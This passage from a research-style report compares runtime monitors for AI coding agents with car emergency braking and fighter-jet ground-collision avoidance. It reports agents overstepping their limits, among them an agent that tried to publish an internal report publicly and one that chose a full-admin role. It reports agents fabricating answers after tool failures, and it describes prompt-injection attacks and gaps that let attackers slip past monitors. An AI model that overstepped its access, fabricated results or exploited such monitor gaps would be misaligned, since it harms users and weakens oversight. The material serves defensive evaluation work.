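Unlike a classifier, the sandbox can contain a harmful action even if no model detects the harm. But according to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review does not check routine actions already allowed inside the sandbox. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to write to would presumably not trigger a review. Claude Code has a similar gap for project edits.

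Trębacz and colleagues report that, in tests on invented cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions. The second figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It drops to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the additional misses were not serious. Auto-review also refused 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been right, since users often approve commands without fully understanding them.

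These results are for an earlier version of the reviewer. It ran on GPT-5.4 in April, but OpenAI had moved it to a specialised model by June, according to *The End of Code Review?* (2026), a practitioner's article. OpenAI released another version around the start of August.

### Separating the monitor from the model

In July 2026, the company Trajectory Labs tested both products against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

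| | Attacks that succeeded without the monitor | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The largest difference is between the models. With no monitor, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 200 times as often as attacks on the Claude models. Even with Auto-review, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than attacks on the Claude models with no monitor.

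For Codex, the number of successful attacks fell from 137 to 42, a reduction of about 70%. This reduction cannot be attributed to the reviewer alone, because the unmonitored setting also removes the sandbox. For Claude, an average success rate of 0.09% across three models with 720 attempts each would mean only two successes, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. A monitor that stopped half of successful attacks would have had a one-in-four chance of stopping both. The zero successes with auto mode are therefore mostly evidence about the models and only weak evidence of how good auto mode is.

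The comparison between the companies is also less direct than it looks in the table. The testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and they used their own browser connection instead of the companies' products, which may have additional safeguards. Researchers have since got past auto mode's classifier, so the result of zero does not hold for every attack.

#### Asking the monitor about calls the agent would not make

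In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a way to test a monitor even when the agent resists attacks. They made Claude Code propose particular tool calls and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. The calls came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. The tasks required some of these calls but not others, such as a payment to an attacker's account.

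Auto mode allowed everything needed for 74 of 581 attacks, or 13%. These attacks would still have needed an agent willing to carry them out, and the Trajectory Labs test suggests that current Claude models rarely are.

Sharma and colleagues ran the same calls through four research systems that limit what an agent may do. They also calculated how much unnecessary access each system left open, giving an irreversible payment 27 times the weight of a harmless read. In the table, every system uses Claude Sonnet 5 to make its decisions.

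| | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 30% | 1–3% | −3.4 points |
| Progent | 10% | 13% | 0 |
| Permission Assistant | 8% | 5% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9% | 32% | −21.6 points |
| AC4A | 11% | 29% | −35.1 points |

Auto mode, the most permissive of the five, seldom interferes with legitimate work but leaves about three times as much unnecessary access open as the others. Progent, which writes a list of permitted calls for each task and updates it as the agent works, left much less open without reducing the number of tasks completed. It may not work as well for coding. AgentDojo's tasks use a fixed set of tools, but a shell command can do almost anything, so a list of permitted calls is much harder to write.

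The score also counts some calls that Anthropic did not mean auto mode to block, such as reading a file the task did not need. Without the weighting, auto mode allowed 54% of unneeded calls, so it blocked the more harmful ones at a higher rate.

When Sharma and colleagues indicated user consent by putting the instruction to make a call in the user's message instead of the agent's background instructions, auto mode allowed every call they presented. They therefore had to keep the instruction out of the user's message to test the classifier at all.

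They also repeated the whole test on identical input, and auto mode gave the same verdict on about 95% of calls. At that rate, two runs of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions would differ on two or three verdicts, even if the classifier had not changed.

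## Tests of what a monitor needs to see before it decides

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile defines which commands the "clean" step runs. In one project they might delete only files that the next build will recreate, while in another they delete the source code and the repository's history. A monitor that reads only the agent's command receives the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for allowing one and blocking the other.

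*Shall We Approve?* uses this example to introduce Caper, a monitor that runs each command before judging it. Auto mode's classifier receives no tool outputs, so it would not see the Makefile's contents even if the agent had just opened the file.

### A trial run in a sandbox

The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Caper handles each command in four steps:

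1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file) and condenses them into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If it allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

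The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, on top of about three seconds for the model's decision.

Caper's developers tested it on 102 dangerous tasks built from 13 small projects. In each task, the agent gets an ordinary request to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command, but in the twin the tool does only its job, so blocking the command there is a false intervention.

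| | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, the same rate at which it blocked the harmless version. Caper cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9% with the same agent inside Claude Code. Both monitors used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna instead of Anthropic's own model, so the 62.7% does not measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. A better classifier might have made auto mode more suspicious of unfamiliar tools, but it would still have had almost no information to distinguish the harmful commands from the harmless ones.

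Few real projects contain a tool that secretly destroys files. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks. At these rates, if one tool in 1,000 were destructive, Caper would make about 12 false blocks for every correct one, and Auto mode would make about 1,000.

A second benchmark, SABER, covers a wider range of harm, such as leaked passwords and weakened security settings. Across its 682 tasks, the harm rate was 19.7% without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. But the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper, down from 57.4% without approval, and Caper blocked 24% of all commands. SABER has no safe twins, so it doesn't measure how many of those blocks were mistaken. The 1.0% is probably too optimistic for work where the limits of the request are less clear.

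### More context, predictions and observations

Caper's developers then varied what the model received before it decided.

| What the model received | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

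More context made the model more cautious without helping it to separate dangerous tasks from safe ones. Harm fell, but false interventions rose.

A model produced the predictions by reading the command and the files it referred to. The predictions reduced harm about as much as observation did (the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks), but they left the model too uncertain to clear the safe twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model could not read.

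No request in this test ever authorised the damage, so the apparent benefit of hiding the conversation in the last row may not carry over to real work. There, the user may want a folder deleted, and the monitor can tell only from the conversation.

For small text files, Caper's report includes the lines that changed. Without those lines, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, entirely in tasks where the tool overwrote a file, because an overwrite then appears only as a change in size. With a weaker model, the report reduced false interventions from 53.9% to 4.9% but did not reduce harm (25.5% without the report, 33.3% with it).

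Timing made a large difference. A system called YoloFS also observes which files a command changes, but it shows the agent a summary afterwards and leaves the agent to undo any damage. Harm occurred in 35.3% of the 102 dangerous runs, over four times Caper's rate. The agent undid something in 66 runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. YoloFS is meant to have a person review the accumulated changes before they become permanent. The test left out that review, so the 35.3% is the harm that would have reached the reviewer.

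A trial run can miss harm that comes later. A program might detect the sandbox and behave well, or wait until the next day to do damage. An attacker might also split the damage across several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who tries to evade Caper.

### Fixed rules over observed effects

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) also runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, but it uses fixed rules instead of a language model's judgement. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not upload the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and then issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the file now contains the inventory.

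Tether labels every file as public, internal, sensitive or secret. A copy gets the original's label, and a file made from several others gets the highest of their labels. Once the agent has read a sensitive file, anything it writes from memory counts as sensitive. If a program reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This catches leaks through any number of intermediate files but also causes some false interventions.

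The policy in the experiments has 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Two of these are that secret data never reaches an outside host and that no action changes a protected system file unless the policy exempts it. As with Simplex, the proofs hold whatever the primary system attempts, and for sequences of any length.

They assume that Tether has correctly worked out what each command did, which Sistla and colleagues could only test. Random tests and an AI agent told to get past Tether exposed several gaps, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. The attacking agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

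Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks through Tether and through an open-source version of auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 5. In some of the auto mode tests, they gave the classifier Tether's rules in writing.

| | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
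| Auto mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with the written rules | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

These are percentages of whole runs, each with many commands, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, which is a percentage of safe calls. Of Tether's 74 false interventions, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, for instance while installing software. Another 17 came from broad searches that happened to open secret files.

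On LinuxArena, the classifier with the written rules may be the better choice. It missed two attacks that Tether caught, but it stopped only a third as many harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would stop about 2,400 more harmless runs for each extra attack it caught. This figure is rough because it is based on only two attacks. On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether was clearly better on both counts.

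The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could model every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined the rules by trying them on benchmark runs, so new attacks might do better. They estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content that such rules cannot make. For example, an agent that puts malicious code into a file it has permission to edit breaks no rule about where data may go. Many other runs use databases or background processes. Tether can detect and block these, but it cannot yet follow what happens inside them, so blocking them would stop harmless ones too.

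### Rules that look up the facts

Sometimes a monitor doesn't need a trial run because the deciding facts are already in a database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* with a simulated airline's customer-service agent. The airline's software would cancel any booking on request, even when the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

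Reddy and colleagues added four short programs that check a proposed change against the database and the policy. An agent running on GPT-4o mini then completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test. Overrides usually prevent some work from being completed, but here the forbidden change would itself have made the task fail.

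The checks varied greatly in quality. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls and was right every time, while the baggage check was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks. In an audit of five candidate checks, removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate, and removing any one of the others raised it. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the checks on the same set of tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

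The cancellation check, which examines only the booking and ignores the customer's story, was most useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the check handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without it succeeded at most once in 16.

In a simulated shop whose software already enforced its own rules, similar checks brought no improvement. There was little left for them to catch.

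### A monitor with nothing to check against

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents tools that sometimes failed or returned incomplete data, and had a stronger language model monitor the agents. An early version of the monitor judged whether the agent's final answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones. Although the monitor was the more capable model, it had no way to verify the answers.

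Kaynar and colleagues replaced most of that judgement with code. The new monitor checks whether the values in an answer appear in any tool's output, and recalculates totals from the retrieved data. It also gives advice after tool errors. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and made-up answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of this gain may come from the advice, since the figures reflect the checks and the advice together.

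The monitor helped much less when answers were based on truncated data, reducing made-up answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one case, a tool returned half of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The sum was correct for the rows the agent had received, and the monitor relied on the same incomplete table, so checking the sum against it could not reveal the error.

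### What the record has to contain

Many rules depend on what happened earlier, such as whether the user approved a payment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo. A typical rule forbids a payment or deletion without earlier approval. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of harmless runs on the banking tasks.

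AgentDojo's users give only one instruction, at the start, so they cannot approve anything later and the approval rule flags every payment. In 52.5% of recorded runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything, so a monitor could apply the same rule much more selectively there.

Kekatos and colleagues improved the payment rule by flagging only payees who had not appeared in the user's account data. On GPT-4o's banking runs, this reduced false interventions from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%. The false intervention figure is imprecise because it comes from only 25 harmless runs, but runs from other models showed the same improvement.

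An attacker can exploit this reliance on history. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account entry for the attacker, the rule stopped flagging 94% of the runs it had caught. They fixed this by making the rule trust a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controlled the account service could still defeat the rule.

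### When the facts change after the check

A monitor's decision can become wrong after it checks an action but before the action takes effect. Suppose an agent reads that a dataset has passed validation and proposes to put it into use. Before that happens, someone may add an audit note to the dataset's record, or a new validation may fail. Both events change the record's version number, but only the failed validation makes the action unsafe.

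Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared ways of handling an interfering change for 16 kinds of operation on a real database. They timed the change to land at the worst moment.

| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Blocks when the change was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| The software checks the conditions, then writes separately | 45.5% | 0% |
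| The write requires that nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| The write requires that this record has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| The write requires that the action's conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

A separate check was no better than no check, because the change landed between the check and the write. With randomly timed changes, the separate check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, so the 45.5% is a worst case. The other three checks are part of the write itself, so they leave no gap.

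Checking the conditions has the best results in the table, but it works only for conditions that somebody has written down. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that the written conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it. The condition check missed all five, while the cruder check for any change to the record stopped three, including the expired approval.

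A check can also fail when the permission is held in another system. When the software confirmed permission with a separate service and then wrote to the database, 9.1% of trials ended in an unsafe write because someone had withdrawn the permission between the two steps.

The explanation given with a block also affects what the agent does next. When no retry was safe, agents retried 48.2% of the time if they learned only that the version had changed and received an outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time if the message included the failed condition and its current value.

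### Actions that cannot be tried first

Caper and Tether can discard a change to a file because nobody outside the sandbox has seen it. *Cordon* (2026) distinguishes local changes like this one, which software can roll back, from outside effects such as messages and network requests, which software must delay, audit or compensate for.

Compensation is a later action that makes up for an earlier one, such as a refund. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out that others can see and act on the original effect in the meantime, and that nothing compensates for an email already sent. *Atomix* (2026) reports a test in which software cancelled a task after the agent had asked to send an email. With compensation, the email still went out under four of the five causes of cancellation. Holding each email until the task was final prevented this in every case, but only if the developer had correctly marked email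 as irreversible.

A monitor can read a held email or payment order before releasing it, but this tells it less than observing the effects would. Tether holds and reads network requests in this way. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) goes further by applying the proposed action to a copy of a model of the organisation's data and checking the result against rules. If the model lacks the necessary facts, the check returns "indeterminate". *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept tentative changes that take effect only when confirmed. A bank could then show what a payment would do before making it, but the bank would have to build that feature.

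A monitor cannot test a physical action by letting it happen, because a car crash or a missile strike cannot be undone. It has to rely on predictions, which in Caper's tests left most of the safe twins blocked. A car's motion is far easier to predict than the behaviour of an unfamiliar program, so a braking system's predictions need not be as inconclusive. A pedestrian's next move is harder to predict than the car's.

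## Records from cars, aircraft and coding agents in use

Drivers, fighter pilots and programmers have used last-moment overrides long enough for there to be records of how well the overrides work. Cars have by far the most records, because police write crash reports and carmakers know which vehicles they built with automatic braking.

### Emergency braking in 98 million vehicles

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a group of carmakers that share data with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A non-profit company, MITRE, runs it and does the analysis. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

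The records do not show how far each vehicle had driven, so PARTS could not compare crashes per mile. Instead, it estimated exposure from crashes in which a car was hit from behind by another driver. A car's own emergency braking should not affect how often this happens, so the number of these crashes gives a rough idea of how much a group of cars drives in traffic.

| | Crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead | Crashes in which the vehicle behind hit the car | Ratio |
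|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The first ratio is 58% lower than the second, but braking does not explain the whole difference. Cars with the system are newer, for example, and different people may drive them. After PARTS adjusted for the driver's age and gender, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, speed limit, vehicle type, model year and several other factors, the reduction was 49% (95% confidence interval: 48% to 50%).

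That narrow interval accounts only for chance. Every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so some of the 49% may come from drivers who braked when they heard the warning, rather than from the system overriding them. PARTS had data on whether the factory had installed the system, but not on whether it was on at the time of the crash, so drivers who switched it off make it look less effective than it is. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with safety equipment, which would make the system look more effective.

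The system prevented a smaller share of crashes in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and at junctions. Darkness and rain also make it harder for drivers to see, so the monitor is weaker in some of the conditions where drivers most need it. PARTS found no such drop for distracted drivers. This makes sense, since a driver who is looking at a phone may miss a car that the camera sees perfectly well. (Police often cannot tell whether a driver was distracted, so the data could hide a real difference.)

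Track tests seem to predict performance on the road to some extent. Vehicle models that failed NHTSA's braking tests prevented fewer crashes in use than the average for all models.

Newer systems work better, with a reduction of 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes as training improved the primary system. The primary system in these cars is a human driver, who probably changes little from one model year to the next, while carmakers keep improving the monitor.

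Few cars built since 2020 lack automatic braking, so PARTS had little to compare the newer cars with. To get the 52%, it assumed that cars had continued to become safer in other ways at the same rate as from 2015 to 2019, and subtracted that improvement. If the rate changed, the 52% is too high or too low.

### Injuries, pedestrians and cyclists

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) used the same data to estimate the effect on crashes of different severity. The table gives the reductions with their 95% confidence intervals.

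| Severity | Crashes into the vehicle ahead | Crashes into pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes (for pedestrians and cyclists, all with a reported injury) | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

Braking that starts too late to prevent a collision can still reduce the speed of impact, which may be why the reduction is larger for moderate injuries than for all crashes. If a crash that would have caused a serious injury causes a minor one instead, it is no longer counted in the bottom row but is still counted in the top one. PARTS cannot determine how many crashes the system prevented and how many it only made less severe.

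The reduction is smaller for serious injuries and deaths. PARTS suggests that many of these crashes involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle. This fits the AAA tests, in which neither car tested at 55 mph stopped in time. There were too few deaths for PARTS to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone.

The estimate for pedestrians and cyclists is much less reliable. In the January data, the raw difference between cars with and without pedestrian braking was 26%, and adjusting for other differences between the cars and their drivers reduced it to 9%. If PARTS missed another difference worth a few percentage points, it would hardly affect the 49% but could account for much of the 9%. The measure of exposure is also less suitable here, because how often a car is hit from behind is a poor indicator of how often it encounters pedestrians.

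Even so, the effect is probably much smaller than for crashes between cars. A vehicle ahead is usually in the lane already, while a pedestrian can step into the road when the car is too close to stop. Poor lighting and dark clothing make people harder to detect, and a system that recognises pedestrians may not recognise a cyclist or someone on a scooter. Partial successes are also harder to see in the data, because a car that slows to walking pace before it hits another car may leave no damage worth reporting, but a person hit at the same speed may still be hurt. PARTS could not test these explanations properly because it had only about 4,200 such crashes involving cars with pedestrian braking.

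### False braking and the delayed US rule

PARTS's method cannot measure the harm from false braking. If a car brakes for no reason and the vehicle behind hits it, the crash goes into the second column of the first table as evidence of how much the car was driven, which would make the system look better than it is.

If automatic braking made cars 10% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead would be 44% instead of 49%. The system would still prevent about three collisions for each one it caused. PARTS assumes that the braking does not affect how often cars are hit from behind, and cites earlier research based on miles driven to support this.

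A rate of false braking per million miles would allow a direct comparison of benefit and harm. But NHTSA is still asking the public and carmakers for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026).

The request is part of a proposal to delay the US rule on emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. Large carmakers would have until September 2031 to comply instead of September 2029, and small ones until September 2032. As of December 2026, the delay is still a proposal. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it an "unnecessary delay" that endangers road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

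Nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the 20 carmakers that voluntarily promised to install it have now done so on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The rule would go further by requiring systems to react to vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph and to pedestrians at up to 45 mph, including in the dark. NHTSA says that 2025 models still don't consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

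False braking is harder to avoid at higher speeds. With the brakes and delay from the earlier stopping-distance example, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 90 mph has to start its override about 113 metres away, 2.8 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, it can wait until 1.6 seconds before impact. An earlier override is more likely to be unnecessary, and the camera has to identify the obstacle from more than three times as far away.

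The standard also includes tests for false braking. A car must drive over a steel plate in the road, and between two parked cars, without braking hard by itself. These tests can detect a system that reliably brakes for a plate, but not one that brakes for a shadow once in 50,000 miles.

### Automatic pull-up in fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS, which recovered the unconscious student pilot's aircraft over Arizona, makes a much easier prediction. According to *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide from the FAA VAIL Project, whose team is building open-source versions, the monitor calculates the aircraft's future path and compares it with a stored map of ground elevations. If a collision is about to happen, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the system relies on GPS and begins the recovery "at the last instant".

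Fighters can use a single recovery manoeuvre because their powerful engines let them climb well. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn quickly, so their versions of the system choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

The designers set three requirements, and preventing collisions comes last:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make flying more dangerous. If it cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a pull-up might fly the aircraft into the ground.
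2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
3. **Avoid ground collisions.**

The system does nothing when it cannot be sure that it would help. This default makes sense because the pilot is almost always in control. Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so most flight paths that point at the ground are safe. Needless pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot, and the FAA VAIL Project also warns that people turn off systems that keep interfering. However, the system gives no protection when its sensors are unreliable, even if the pilot is also in trouble.

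The late pull-up that Hobbs and colleagues describe serves the second requirement.

#### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, gives the highest count of F-16 pilots saved. Its *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves, involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither dates its total, so the difference may only mean that one is older. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

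Before the system entered service, the US Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet, according to DefenceTalk. It is already credited with saving nearly 14 aircraft and more than 10 people. This is encouraging, but the forecast was for crashes prevented, and the credited saves may include some pilots who would have recovered by themselves.

A list of saves also leaves out the failures. The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 had flown into the ground under control in the more than eight years since the system was installed. That would be better evidence than the saves, but the project does not explain how it classifies crashes in which the system had switched itself off. None of these sources gives the number of needless pull-ups or the hours flown, so we cannot compare the rates of benefit and harm.

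AFRL says Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will install it on two more types of aircraft.

### A version for small aircraft

NASA's Armstrong centre also designed a version for small civilian aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), researchers connected it to a recovery autopilot and simulated more than 60,000 conditions. It prevented 98.5% of collisions. They also ran it on recorded aircraft positions from more than 8,000 real flights, and it would have intervened unnecessarily on more than 30% of them, mostly near airports.

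Those flights lasted about 3,000 hours in total, so a pilot could expect at least one needless pull-up roughly every 75 minutes of flight. The large number near airports is not surprising, because every landing is a descent towards the ground and a monitor that predicts only the aircraft's path needs another way to recognise a runway. A sudden climb just before touchdown, when the aircraft is low and slow, could itself be dangerous.

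The 98.5% figure doesn't measure false interventions, because the simulations that produced it tested protection from collisions. If one flight in 100,000 were heading for a collision, the system would interfere needlessly on more than 30,000 flights for each collision it prevented. The researchers call the system's protection exceptional but conclude that the system needs further tuning. Tuning might greatly reduce false interventions, but some of the changes that do so could also lower the 98.5%.

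### Auto mode in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent did, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 meant a change that the user could easily undo, 7 meant damage to a system in live use, such as deleting rows from its database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

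Anthropic reports that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

#### The missing denominator

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. To compare the risk of each mode, we would also need to know how many sessions ran in each and what share Anthropic's systems flagged.

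Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The percentages would then mean 63 sessions with serious harm under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Auto mode's advantage disappears if its sessions are flagged at least 2.6 times as often. This could happen if a blocked command is a reason to flag a session, because many auto mode sessions would then be flagged for harm that never occurred. Anthropic does not say what triggers a flag.

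Session length, however, may bias a per-session comparison against auto mode. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, they have more chances to go wrong, and comparing per action would favour auto mode more than comparing per session does.

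#### Who chooses manual approval

Anthropic did not assign people to a mode at random. One engineer at the software company Gusto, interviewed by Vorwerck, turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible, such as work where the agent has access to a live database and could delete its rows.

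This could explain part of the difference at the highest severity levels, but it is a weaker explanation at the lower levels, where the harm does not require access to a live system. Accounts that share their data may also differ from those that do not. For example, companies with sensitive code may be less willing to share data.

#### Errors the grader may share with the classifier

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier's most common mistake was to treat a vague request as consent. If the model that graded the sessions makes the same mistake, it will record some of the harmful actions that auto mode let through as requested by the user and leave them out of the 2.4%. The same model graded the manual sessions, but no classifier had filtered those actions first, so a smaller share of the harmful ones would be the kind it misreads.

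People could measure this effect by checking a sample of the grades, but Anthropic does not report such a check. It also does not report the number of sessions behind either percentage, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The result is some evidence in favour of auto mode, but much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide.

#### Three blocked incidents

Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In the first, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the second, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

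These case reports show that the classifier can stop expensive mistakes by an agent that nobody was attacking. Anthropic chose which cases to describe, so we can't use them to estimate how often the classifier stops such mistakes.

A count of blocks would not be enough either, because some of the blocks may be false. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had at least one block, which the company and Anthropic take as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the 0.4% false-positive rate from Anthropic's March tests, a session in which the classifier checks 26 safe calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block. If Gusto's sessions are about that long, false blocks alone could account for the whole figure, and someone would have to read the blocked commands to find out whether they do.

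### What counts as a save

The three records measure success in different ways.

| | Evidence of benefit | What it is compared with | Evidence on false interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Cars without the system, after adjustment | NHTSA is still asking for data |
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | 11 or 12 aircraft saved | What would probably have happened without it | Missing from the published counts |
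| Auto mode | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged sessions | 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval | Blocks in about 10% of one company's sessions, right and wrong together |

For cars, the 49% compares large groups, so nobody has to judge whether a particular driver would have braked anyway.

Each Auto GCAS save is a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered without the system. That judgement is convincing when the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving, as in the Arizona case, which *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes as the fourth confirmed save. It is less certain when the pilot was awake but disoriented. The system's late timing helps, because a pilot who has not reacted with a second or so left was probably not going to. A system that pulled up ten seconds earlier could be credited with many more saves, but most of them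 would be doubtful.

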